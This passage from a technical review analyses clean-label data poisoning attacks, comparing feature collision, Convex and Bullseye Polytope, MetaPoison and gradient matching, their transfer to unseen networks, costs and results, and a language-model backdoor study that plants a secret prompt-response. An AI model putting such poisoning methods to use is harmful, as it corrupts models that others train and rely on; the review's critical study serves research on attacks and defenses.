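$$\min_{\{p_j\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

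This loss is zero only when the average of the poisons' features equals the target's features. For the target at (1.5, 0), the squared distance to that average is 1.25, so the optimizer keeps moving the poisons. Fixing the weights also removes the slow step. Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes to run 4,000 iterations, while Convex Polytope took 1,002 minutes.

Zhu and colleagues describe feature collision as the special case of their attack with equal weights. The *Bullseye Polytope* researchers point out that this is wrong, and a standard identity shows the difference. With $\bar z$ for the average of the poisons' features,

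$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|z_j-z_t\|^2\ =\ k\,\|\bar z-z_t\|^2\ +\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\|z_j-\bar z\|^2 .$$

Feature collision minimizes the distance between each poison and the target in feature space. Bullseye Polytope minimizes only the distance between the poisons' mean and the target, and ignores how far the poisons spread out. The poisons can therefore stay far from the target if their offsets from it cancel when averaged.

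The researchers also give a more general argument for equal weights. Training shuffles its data, so the order of the poisons should not matter. A theorem about functions of sets then implies that the victim's prediction depends on the poisons only through the average of some transformation of them. But that transformation may differ from the surrogate's features, and the researchers acknowledge that their argument is not a formal proof.

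### Results when the victim's features are frozen

Both teams used nearly the same design to test their attacks in linear fine-tuning. The surrogates and victims had trained on the same 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each victim then got a new linear classifier trained on 500 other images, 50 per class, and five of the 50 ship images were poisons. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 25.5 on the 0–255 scale, about three times the limit in *MetaPoison*. Each attack targeted one of 50 frog photographs. Two of the eight victims, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had architectures that none of the 18 surrogates used.

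Convex Polytope succeeded in about half the trials or more on most victims. *Bullseye Polytope* reports that Convex Polytope's success rate was on average 20 percentage points higher than feature collision's. Convex Polytope's poisons also showed fewer traces of the target. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) summarizes the result as 50% success in black-box settings with 1% of the training data poisoned. However, the 1% refers to the small fine-tuning set, and most of the victims were grey-box by the definitions used here.

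The comparison with feature collision was also uneven. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that Convex Polytope had a strict limit on pixel changes, while feature collision had only a penalty for large changes. When they gave both attacks one surrogate and the same limit of 8, each succeeded in 7% of trials on unfamiliar architectures.

Centering the target helped modestly with frozen features. After 800 iterations, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 42.5% of trials and Convex Polytope in 37.25%. With ten poisons instead of five, the rates were 57.75% and 51.25%.

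To test whether the gain comes from centering the target or just from fixing the weights in advance, the researchers ran nine variants of Bullseye Polytope with fixed but unequal weights. They measured how even the weights were by their entropy, $-\sum_j c_j\log_2 c_j$, which for five poisons has a maximum of $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ when all the weights are equal. Variants with higher entropy generally succeeded more often, especially on the two unfamiliar architectures, so centering does seem to help. The weights Convex Polytope produced had an average entropy of about 1.70, the same as if the weight were spread evenly over 3.2 poisons.

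The triangle may not fully explain the result, though, because five points span at most four dimensions and these networks' feature spaces have hundreds. Most possible shifts would push the target out of the hull wherever it started, since a central position protects only against shifts along the hull.

Equal weights could also help when the victim fails to fit one of the poisons. Suppose the victim gives the poisons at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) scores of 1, −1.5 and 1, so it mislabels the second. The attack fails for the target on the edge, which gets the average of the first two scores, −0.25, but succeeds for the target at the center, which gets the average of all three, about 0.17. More even weights increase both this benefit and the geometric one, so the entropy test cannot separate them.

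Victims often failed to fit some of the poisons. The table gives results for Bullseye Polytope after 800 iterations, averaged over the eight victims.

| Number of poisons | Largest pixel change (0–255 scale) | Share of poisons labeled "ship" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 96% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 82% | 33% |
| 5 | 25.5 | 84% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 76.5 | 86% | 43.25% |
| 3 | 25.5 | 82% | 28% |
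| 10 | 25.5 | 89% | 57.75% |

In the first row, the victim models fit nearly all the poisons, but the attack almost always failed because the poisons were changed too little to surround the target. Raising the limit on these changes to 7.7 made the attack succeed much more often. Beyond a limit of about 13, the loss stopped improving and the success rate changed little.

Adding poisons made it more likely that ships would outnumber frogs near the target in the victim's feature space. It did not generally bring the poisons' average closer to the target. When an attack failed, the researchers usually found clean frogs near the target. The victim then labeled the target a frog, and in most cases it labeled a few of the poisons as frogs too.

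Bullseye Polytope is also much stronger than feature collision when the poisons don't have to transfer. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on a frozen ResNet-18 that the attacker knew, with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and pixel limits of 8, 16 and 22. Without a defense, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials and feature collision in 15–35%. A higher success rate on an unknown victim may therefore be partly due to a stronger attack rather than a smaller loss in transfer. Indeed, in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% on a known network to 8.5% on unfamiliar architectures.

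### When the surrogate and victim share no training data

In the experiments above, the attacker trained the surrogates on the same images used to train the victim's network. That may be realistic if the victim starts from a public model trained on a public dataset, but often the attacker will have only similar images.

*Bullseye Polytope* tested this by training the victims on the first 2,400 CIFAR-10 images of each class. It trained one group of surrogates on images 1,201–3,600, half of which were also in the victims' training data, and another on images 2,401–4,800, none of which were. The victims again used linear fine-tuning.

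With half the images in common, Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by about 6 percentage points, averaged over the whole optimization. The lead grew to about 9 points when Bullseye Polytope also averaged the poisons' features over several random dropout draws. With no images in common, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and centering brought almost no benefit. Perhaps the target landed so far from the hull that its position relative to the edges no longer mattered.

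All the images still came from the same ten classes of the same collection, and the victims' architectures were the same as before. So networks can learn features different enough to defeat most attacks just because they were trained on different images of the same classes. The researchers note that poisoning studies usually allow some overlap in training data, which makes for a less strict test. Zhu and colleagues were more optimistic after a similar test with 12 surrogates, concluding that their attack "may remain powerful" without the victim's training data.

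Both teams' experiments pre-trained and fine-tuned the victim on different images from the same collection. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, argue that this does not represent "true" transfer learning, where the pre-training and fine-tuning data usually differ somewhat. They also pre-trained a network on CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same classes, before fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 images. But they were testing defenses and counted only attacks that had already succeeded without a defense, so their results don't show whether the change made poisoning harder.

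### When the victim retrains its features

The proposition assumes that a linear classifier works on fixed features. End-to-end fine-tuning breaks that assumption, although some changes to the features would do no harm. If training replaced $f$ with $Af+a$, for any matrix $A$ and vector $a$, then

$$Af(t)+a=\sum_j c_j\big(Af(p_j)+a\big)\quad\text{whenever}\quad f(t)=\sum_j c_jf(p_j),$$

and the target would stay in the hull. Rotating, stretching or shifting the whole feature space therefore leaves the guarantee intact.

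A deep network can also warp its feature space during training. In the triangle example, this could produce a small circular boundary around the target at (1, 1) that leaves all three poisons outside. Training favors any change that makes the poisons easier to recognize as ships, but it does not require the target to stay between them.

That would explain why attacks on the last layer alone succeeded less than 5% of the time. For their multi-layer version, Zhu and colleagues split each surrogate into blocks and applied the objective to the output of every block. They argued that this should help because a classifier built on earlier layers generalizes less well, so the target is more likely to lie apart from the other frogs at those layers. They also argued that attacking several depths at once has some of the effect of adding more varied surrogates.

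The multi-layer attack did much better, but no theorem supports it. The layers after an early block are not a linear classifier, so they may classify a point between the poisons differently from the poisons. An exact collision, where two images have identical features at some layer, would avoid this problem because all later layers must produce the same output for both images, however the victim retrains those layers. But retraining the earlier layers can undo the collision, as happened in Shafahi and colleagues' frog experiment.

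Centering the target helped more here than with frozen features. With 12 surrogates and the multi-layer objective, Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by an average of 18 percentage points, or 27 with the repeated dropout draws. The researchers stopped every attack after 1,500 iterations to save time. Convex Polytope generally converges more slowly, so this limit may explain part of the lead.

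The poisons still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, even with the target centered. GoogLeNet's absence from the surrogates can't alone be the reason, because Bullseye Polytope also beat Convex Polytope on MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, which were absent too. Neither team tried adding GoogLeNet to the surrogates in this setting, so we don't know whether a better choice of surrogates would have been enough, or whether GoogLeNet is also better at separating the poisons from the target.

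De Gaspari and colleagues provide some indirect support for attacking several layers. They recorded the mean and variance of each image's features at every normalization layer of a ResNet18. By this measure, ship poisons that worked resembled frogs, while those that failed still resembled ships. This held for feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. However, the attacker knew the network and the victim kept it frozen, so the result does not show that the resemblance would survive retraining.

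### Rebuilding the surrogates as the poisons change

*VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020), a later attack on speech recognition, keeps the centered objective but changes the surrogates' training data. It targets systems that cut a recording into short frames and classify each one with a neural network. To make such a system transcribe "eight" as "nine", the attacker must change the labels of a series of frames. For each target frame, the attack adjusts a group of poison frames until their average features match that frame's features.

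The victims trained from scratch, so a fixed set of pre-trained surrogates would have represented them poorly. At the start of each round, the attacker trained new surrogates from random weights on the latest poisoned data, then adjusted the poisons to center the target again. The surrogates had already been trained on the earlier poisons, as a victim would be. In the image attacks, by contrast, the surrogates never trained on the poisons.

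The attack succeeded for 26 of 30 targets on recordings of spoken digits when it used eight surrogates and changed about 0.17% of the audio. With one surrogate, it succeeded for 13. These figures may be inflated because the algorithm stops as soon as the poisons work on a newly trained network. But the same poisons also succeeded for 24 to 26 targets when the victim used different layer sizes or training settings.

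Aghakhani and colleagues then trained the surrogates on half of the speakers and a victim with a different architecture on the other half. The attack still succeeded for 26 of 30 targets (87%), compared with 20–25% in the image experiments without shared data.

The two results are hard to compare. The speech networks were small, with two or three fully connected hidden layers, so a new architecture differed far less from the surrogates than GoogLeNet does from a ResNet. The attack also added heavy noise to the poisoned frames, with about 60% of the power of the original sound. Listeners still transcribed 87% of a sample of the poisons with their original words, so some were not clean-label. The experiments also didn't compare new surrogates with fixed ones, so they don't show how much of the success came from the retraining.

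## How can a poison work on a network trained from scratch?

A feature collision needs a feature space that exists before the attack, and a network trained from scratch has none. When Huang and colleagues trained new networks on CIFAR-10 data that contained collision poisons, no attack succeeded at any budget. But the attacker can still count on the victim learning by gradient descent. Each training step computes which change in the weights would lower the loss on a small batch of images, then moves the weights a little in that direction. MetaPoison and gradient matching, two attacks from 2020, choose poisons for their effect on these updates.

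### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison takes a partly trained surrogate with weights $\theta_0$ and simulates its next two training steps on data that includes the poisons $X$:

$$\begin{aligned}\theta_1&=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(X;\theta_0),\\ \theta_2&=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(X;\theta_1),\\ X&\leftarrow X-\beta\,\nabla_X\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).\end{aligned}$$

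Here $\alpha$ is the surrogate's learning rate, $\beta$ is the step size for the poisons, and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss on the target. The gradient in the last line runs back through both training steps, so it measures how a change to a pixel now would affect the target's classification two steps later. The algorithm then clips any change that exceeds the perturbation bound.

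An approximation for a single step shows why this works:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)\approx\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0)-\alpha\,\big\langle\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0),\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(X;\theta_0)\big\rangle .$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the poisons lowers the attacker's loss as a side effect.

Huang and colleagues compute the gradient through only two training steps, although a full run in these experiments takes roughly 100,000. They explain that the nearest steps account for most of the gradient and that numerical errors build up over longer stretches. An exact gradient for one run would also fit the poisons to that run's starting weights and batch order, which will differ in the victim's run.

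The victim will encounter the poisons at every stage of training, from random weights to a nearly finished network. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates, each one epoch (a full pass through the data) further into training than the one before. It repeats the following cycle 60 times:

1. Copy each surrogate, train the copy for the two look-ahead steps and record the attacker's loss.
2. Average the 24 losses and adjust the poisons to lower the average.
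3. Train the original surrogates normally for one more epoch, and restart any that have reached the last stage from new random weights.

The cycle approximates the average over random starts and training paths that Huang and colleagues took as the true objective.

### Which parts of MetaPoison matter

Poisons that Huang and colleagues made with only one surrogate were ineffective, which supports the finding that such poisons overfit to that network at that epoch. Success rose as they added surrogates and leveled off at around 24. This test does not separate the effect of using more networks from the effect of covering more training stages, since a single surrogate can represent only one stage at a time.

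The evidence that restarting the surrogates helps is weaker. Over 100 victim training runs, poisons succeeded 60% of the time with restarts and 51% when each surrogate kept its original starting weights. Even if each version had 100 runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the 9-point gap could easily be chance.

Looking only one step ahead produced clearly worse poisons. Success rates were about the same for two to nine steps and slightly higher for twelve.

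The surrogates' loss is a poor guide to when the poisons are ready. In a test with 10% of the training images poisoned, Huang and colleagues used a loss that is negative when the network gives the target the attacker's label. Its average over the surrogates fell from about 9 to 4 in the first 25 updates to the poisons and then stayed there, so two steps of training on the poisons were not enough to flip the target's label. But further updates, up to 200, kept making victims trained on the poisons easier to fool. Each batch needs to move the weights only slightly, because a victim trains on thousands of batches.

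Plots of the features in one successfully attacked network suggest how the poisons' effects add up. The network had trained on 50 poisoned images from the attacker's chosen class. In its early layers, the poisons lay among images of the target's class. They joined their own class only in the last layer, and the target moved with them. The network had apparently learned to classify the poisons correctly by using features that they shared with the target. Feature collision requires the poisons' features to nearly match the target's, but this attack did not.

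### How well MetaPoison transferred

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of trials, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. For dog poisons and bird targets, it succeeded in 72% of trials on ResNet20. Success fell sharply when the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although a few attacks worked even at 0.01%.

Huang and colleagues varied the poison budget by drawing subsets from a common pool of 5,000 poisons. In a separate test, 500 poisons drawn from such a pool worked better than poisons optimized as a set of only 500. Huang and colleagues suggest that a larger set may be easier to optimize. The result helps an attacker who cannot ensure that every poison enters the victim's training set.

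They also changed the victim's training settings without recomputing the poisons. The surrogates were small convolutional networks trained with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no augmentation or other regularization. The victims had the same architecture, and the researchers tested each setting on ten target birds with 30 victims per bird. Large changes in the learning rate or batch size reduced the poisons' success somewhat, as did random crops and flips of the training images, but most of the effect remained. The researchers had expected augmentation to weaken the poisons more, since it moves the poisoned pixels around.

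Results varied more when the architecture changed. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other architectures, but poisons made on VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet20 than ResNet20's poisons did on VGG13. Attacks made on ResNet20 itself usually worked, so the network isn't simply hard to poison. VGG13's poisons also worked on new VGG13 networks, so they seem to have depended on something specific to that design. Huang and colleagues note that VGG13 lacks batch normalization, which rescales features within each batch and may keep poisons from overfitting. They advise attackers to compute poisons on the strongest architecture they have.

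They then ran a fully black-box test on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the architecture or training method. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dog images made on ResNet20 and had the service train 20 models, two for each of ten target bird images. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the success rate was just over 15%. Each model accounts for 5 percentage points, so this figure reflects only a few successes.

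### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues replaced the simulated training steps with a direct comparison of gradients. If the attacker could insert the target into the training set with the wrong label, the victim would learn the mistake from that image's gradient. Gradient matching adjusts correctly labeled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction:

$$\mathcal B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

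Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the mislabeled target and $g_p$ is the total gradient of the $P$ poisons. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so $\mathcal B$ is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker trains one clean surrogate, freezes its weights $\theta$ and adjusts the poisons' pixels to reduce $\mathcal B$. The gradients cover the weights in every layer, whereas the basic feature-collision attack compares only the final features.

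MetaPoison's one-step approximation contains an inner product of the attacker's gradient and the training gradient. Gradient matching uses almost the same quantity but divides out the gradients' lengths, so it compares only their directions. Gradients vary enormously in size during training, so a poison that matches the length of the target's gradient at one point will not match it later. In a test on ResNet-18, matching direction alone succeeded in 91% of trials, while matching both direction and length succeeded in 61%. In very narrow versions of the network, matching both worked better.

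Normalization may also help explain why gradient matching works well with a one-step idea when one step was too few for MetaPoison. But nobody has isolated the cause, and gradient matching adds random restarts and simulated augmentation, which also raise its success rate.

Geiping and colleagues compared several objectives on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. They tested the two collision objectives in their own attack, with the same surrogate and augmentation, and ran MetaPoison with its original code. Each entry is an average over ten targets, with eight newly trained victims per target.

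| Objective | Six-layer convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

The pixel limit was 16 for ResNet-18 and 32 for the small network, except that MetaPoison used 16 on both because it did worse at 32. The collision objectives almost never worked on ResNet-18, but they worked fairly well on the small network. That network's weights started at random, so training from scratch does not always defeat these objectives. MetaPoison was tuned for a limit of 8 combined with color changes, so these settings may have put it at a disadvantage.

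### The descent proposition and its gap

Geiping and colleagues prove that aligned gradients can make ordinary training minimize the attacker's loss. Suppose the victim trains by gradient descent with step size $\alpha_k$ at step $k$. Let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between the gradient of its training loss, $\nabla\mathcal L$, and the gradient of the attacker's loss, $\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$. If $\Lambda$ limits how fast the second gradient can change as the weights move, then

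$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k+1})\ \le\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^k)-\alpha_k\|\nabla\mathcal L\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\|\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2\Lambda\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2 .$$

The middle term is the gain from moving in a helpful direction, and the last is the most that curvature can take back. The gain is larger whenever

$$\alpha_k\Lambda\ <\ \cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal L\|}.$$

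The attacker's loss therefore falls at each step if the angle is below 90 degrees and the step is small enough. (*Witches' Brew* prints the ratio upside down in its main text but correctly in the proof.) If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onward, then according to the proposition, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero. This also requires that the steps not shrink so fast that training stalls first, a condition missing from the published statement.

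Even then, the victim reaches only a point where the attacker's loss is flat. The loss may still be high there, and the victim may still classify the target correctly.

The main difficulty for poison transfer is that the proposition requires alignment at the weights the victim passes through, $\theta^0,\theta^1,\theta^2$ and so on, while the attack produces it only at the surrogate's final weights. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and call the alignment requirement the proposition's strongest assumption. A victim that starts from different random weights may never come near the surrogate's final weights. If the victim has a different architecture, its weights belong to a different space.

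This gap disappears in a linear classifier with two classes and frozen features. The gradient for each image is a multiple of its feature vector, so the angle between two images' gradients stays the same however the weights change. With one more layer, the angle can change with the weights. In the toy example from earlier, the target is at (2, 0) and the poison is at (1, 1). Suppose a network computes the score $s=v\,(u_1x_1+u_2x_2)$ and labels an image "dog" if the score is above 3. Training on the poison with the label "dog" moves the weights $(u_1,u_2,v)$ in the direction that raises the poison's score fastest.

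| Network | Weights $(u_1,u_2,v)$ | Direction that raises the target's score | Direction that raises the poison's score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | 0.87 |
| Victim | (1, −2, ½) | (1, 0, 2) | (½, ½, −1) | −0.55 |

Training on the poison also pushes the target toward "dog" in the surrogate, but it pushes the target away from "dog" in the victim, even though the two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their weights.

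A second gap is that the attack aligns only the gradient of the poisons, while the proposition concerns the gradient of the whole training set, which may be 99% clean. The poisons have to outweigh the clean images, which usually push the other way because learning to recognize birds makes a network less likely to call the target bird a dog.

Geiping and colleagues offer two reasons to think that alignment carries over. First, if the attacker can change pixels without limit, the best poison is a copy of the target, whose gradient matches at every set of weights. Second, they tracked alignment while training one clean and one poisoned ResNet-18. The average cosine was positive in both networks early on, then turned negative in the clean one but stayed positive in the poisoned one. This is direct evidence that alignment can last through a training run, but from only one architecture.

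### How well gradient matching transferred

The table compares tests of both attacks on architectures that were not among the surrogates. All the victim models were trained from scratch, except possibly the AutoML models, whose training Google did not disclose.

| Attack | Surrogate | Victim | Images poisoned | Pixel limit | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | ResNet20 | VGG13 and a small convolutional network | 1% of CIFAR-10 | 8, plus color changes | 10 targets, several victims each | over 70% |
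| MetaPoison | ResNet20 | Google AutoML | 0.5% of CIFAR-10 | 8, plus color changes | 20 | over 15% |
| Gradient matching | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | 1% of CIFAR-10 | 8 | 100 | 36% |
| Gradient matching | ResNet-18 | VGG11 | 1% of CIFAR-10 | 8 | 100 | 8% |
| Gradient matching | ResNet-18 | Google AutoML | 0.1% of ImageNet | 32 | 5, all with one target | 1 of 5 |

On new ResNet-18 networks, the same gradient-matching poisons succeeded in 45% of trials. The success rate was about a fifth lower on MobileNet-V2 and more than four-fifths lower on VGG11. When Geiping and colleagues included VGG11 among the surrogates, the rate on VGG11 rose to 35%, so that architecture can be poisoned.

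The table does not show that MetaPoison transfers better than gradient matching, because the two were tested under different conditions. MetaPoison's victim networks were trained without augmentation or weight decay, its poisons could also alter the images' colors, and all its targets in these tests were birds. The gradient-matching trials used victims trained with standard augmentation and a variety of class pairs.

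Geiping and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used publicly available pre-trained networks as surrogates and trained the victims from scratch. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and a pixel limit of 8, the attack succeeded in 80% of trials on ResNet-18. With 0.1% of the images poisoned and a limit of 16, poisons made on one architecture could also work on others. Each of these averages comes from ten runs.

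The ImageNet budgets cover a large share of the poisoned class. All the poisons for a target come from one class, and a 1% budget in CIFAR-10 covers a tenth of a class. An average ImageNet class holds only 0.1% of the images, so a 0.1% budget means altering nearly every photograph in the class, and a 0.05% budget about half. One of the attacks poisoned the Labrador class, and someone who posts pictures online would rarely control such a large share of a model's training images of Labradors.

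However, the attack can succeed even when the victim does not train on every poison. In one test, it succeeded in all five runs when victims trained on a random half of the poisoned ImageNet data, and in three when they trained on 30%. When the surrogate had also trained on a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four runs at 50% and three at 30%.

The AutoML attack used the ImageNet poisons, with the limit on pixel changes raised to 32, against one target, a photograph of an otter. Google's service trained five models on the data. The attacker's label, "Labrador retriever", was among the top five predictions in all five models but came first in only one, the only success by the definition used for the other attacks. Five runs with one photograph are too few to estimate a general success rate, and the poisons could change each pixel four times as much as in the CIFAR-10 transfer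 tests.

### What the two attacks cost

MetaPoison takes a lot of computation because it runs all 24 surrogates through the training data for every update to the poisons. Geiping and colleagues count two look-ahead passes and one ordinary pass per surrogate, then double the total because the attack must also differentiate through the steps. Over 60 updates, this equals 8,640 epochs of normal training. Training the surrogates to their staggered starting points adds a few hundred more, for a total of about 8,900. Huang and colleagues reported about six hours on one graphics processor for the small network on CIFAR-10.

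Gradient matching needs one trained surrogate and then processes only the poisons. In the standard CIFAR-10 attack, it updates 500 images 250 times and repeats the search from eight random starting points. This takes a million image passes, the same number as 20 epochs of normal training, although each pass requires more computation because the attack differentiates a gradient. Training the surrogate adds about 40 epochs.

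The difference determines whether an attack on a large dataset is practical. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days of processor time to poison ImageNet for a ResNet-18. Gradient matching with a downloaded surrogate took less than four hours, a reduction by a factor of at least 3,000.

### Differentiating through more of training

Researchers still use gradient matching. Han and colleagues chose it in 2026 to test their defense on networks trained from scratch. Faster methods have now made it practical to differentiate through hundreds or thousands of training steps, which Huang and colleagues avoided partly because they feared overfitting.

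Engstrom and colleagues, whose attack lowered overall accuracy, differentiated through the most training, an entire 12-epoch run on CIFAR-10. Their poisons damaged each newly initialized network, so unrolling a long run need not tie the poisons to that run if the attacker keeps changing it. Most of the damage also carried over to ordinary training, but the ordinary network differed from the surrogate in details such as pooling type, the position of normalization layers and output scale, which are small changes compared with moving from a ResNet to a VGG network.

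In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how much the number of steps matters. They trained a text generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2, a small language model, on the paraphrases would leave a picture of the number 67 in its weights, readable from which weights rose and which fell. They computed the generator's training signal through 1, 8 or 96 steps of GPT-2's training, and always tested the result by training GPT-2 for 96 steps. Computing the signal through more steps tended to give better and steadier results, though the relationship was weak. Only the 96-step version produced a perfect picture, and it took two attempts.

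The optimizer mattered more. The method worked when the simulated training used Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, but failed with plain stochastic gradient descent, whose steps MetaPoison unrolls. An attacker who simulates the wrong optimizer may therefore gain little from simulating more steps. However, every GPT-2 model started from the same pre-trained weights, so these experiments did not test whether the poisons work on models trained from new random weights.

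*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) returned to the inverse-Hessian formula, using an approximation that takes less computation to alter 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Over 2,000 trials on a small ResNet, the rate at which the network chose the attacker's label rose from 10% to 37%. The rate started at 10% because the trials used all ten labels for each target image, including the correct one. In the trials where the attacker's label was incorrect, the network chose it at least 30% of the time.

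*Infusion* also exchanged poisons between the ResNet and a simple convolutional network, using 300 test images. Transfer was weak in both directions but stronger from the simple network to the ResNet. In MetaPoison's tests, poisons from the ResNet transferred better, so the advice to use the strongest architecture may not hold in general. The two *Infusion* networks also used different optimizers, which could explain some of the asymmetry. The victims retrained for only the last of ten epochs, starting from a clean checkpoint, so this was not training from scratch.

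The clearest recent test on new random starts used language models. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to make a model give a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appeared in its training data. They computed the poisons at a single checkpoint of one model, as in the image attack, then trained new models from scratch on data in which less than 0.005% of the text was poisoned.

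They also tried every combination of surrogate and victim among models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. On the smallest victim, poisons made with larger surrogates worked better than those made with a surrogate of its own size. The reported probability of getting such results by chance was about 1 in 1,200 with the smallest surrogate, 1 in 4 million with the middle one and 1 in 30 billion with the largest.

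These figures make the difference look more dramatic than it was. There were four secrets, each with a response of one token (a word or piece of a word). A hit meant that the token was among the model's ten most likely out of 49,136. The three probabilities match one, two and three hits out of four. These hits are strong evidence that the poisons had an effect, but weak evidence that larger surrogates are better. Reaching the top ten is also easier than becoming the top prediction, which is what counts as success for an image classifier.

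All the models had the same tokenizer and basic design, and differed mainly in size. The poisons were also far from clean-label, since they read as strings of unrelated words and an off-the-shelf text-quality filter classified all of them as low quality.

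## What do ensembles, augmentation, restarts and flat minima each add?

Attackers usually combine several techniques to make poisons work on networks they have not seen, so an attack's overall success rate doesn't show which technique helped. Computing the poisons on an ensemble of several surrogates at once accounts for differences between networks. Simulating random crops and flips accounts for the victim's augmentation. Restarts repeat the attacker's search for good poisons, since any one search may end in a poor solution. The newest technique is to look for flat minima, which are solutions that still work when the network's weights change a little.

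### Ensembles

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared using one surrogate network with using several in linear fine-tuning. They pre-trained networks on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and then trained new classifiers on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8. The known network was a ResNet-18, and the figures for other architectures are averages over VGG11 and MobileNetV2.

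| Attack | Poisons | One surrogate, known network | One surrogate, other architectures | Ensemble, known network | Ensemble, other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 23% | 7% | 17% | 19.5% |
| Feature collision | 100 | 59% | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| Feature collision | 250 | 93% | 17% | 79% | 69% |
| Convex Polytope | 50 | 24% | 8% | 22% | 22% |
| Convex Polytope | 100 | 38% | 2.5% | 33% | 28% |
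| Convex Polytope | 250 | 49% | 5% | 47% | 37% |

With 250 feature-collision poisons, using an ensemble instead of one surrogate lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points on the known network and raised it by 52 on the others. Some loss is expected, because a poison that has to work on several networks within the same pixel limit will usually work less well on each, as in the two-dimensional example. Adding poisons also helped more with the ensemble. With one surrogate, going from 50 to 250 poisons raised feature collision's success rate by 70 points on the known network but by only 10 on the other architectures. With the ensemble, the gain on the other architectures was about 50 points.

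These gains are evidence of transfer to an unknown victim only if VGG11 and MobileNetV2 were not in the ensemble. Schwarzschild and colleagues say only that the attacker used "several architectures", but the only architectures they list as pre-trained on CIFAR-100 are ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. If the surrogates came from that list, the ensemble included at least one of the two supposedly unfamiliar architectures, and probably both. The results would then show that an attacker can fit poisons to several known architectures at once, but not that these poisons work on an architecture outside the ensemble.

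The poisoning budget was also extreme. The fine-tuning set had 250 images per class and all the poisons came from one class, so an attacker with 250 poisons altered every image in that class.

Geiping and colleagues provide a clearer comparison for training from scratch because they tried two kinds of ensemble. The first used four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one, to cover differences in initialization. It raised gradient matching's success on ResNet-18 from 45% to 55%, but left it almost unchanged on MobileNet-V2 (37%) and VGG11 (7%). Each figure comes from 100 trials, so even the 10-point rise could be due to chance.

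The mixed ensemble that raised success on VGG11 to 35% contained two networks of each architecture, including MobileNet-V2. Yet its poisons succeeded only 38% of the time on MobileNet-V2, barely more often than poisons made on a single ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 poisons apparently already worked about as well on MobileNet-V2 as this attack allows, so the remaining failures there probably weren't caused by an unfamiliar architecture.

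Neither study compared a mixed ensemble with a single surrogate on an architecture absent from both, the comparison that matters most to a black-box attacker. The tests of Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope included architectures outside the ensemble, often with good results, but always used 12 or 18 surrogates, so there is no single-surrogate result for comparison.

Ensembles take a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train every surrogate and run the poisons through all of them at each step. Geiping and colleagues left them out of their ImageNet attacks for this reason.

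### Dropout as a cheap ensemble

Zhu and colleagues left dropout on while computing poisons, which gives the attacker some of an ensemble's variety without training or storing more networks. But the versions of a surrogate produced by dropout all share one architecture and draw on the same weights, so they vary much less than separately trained networks.

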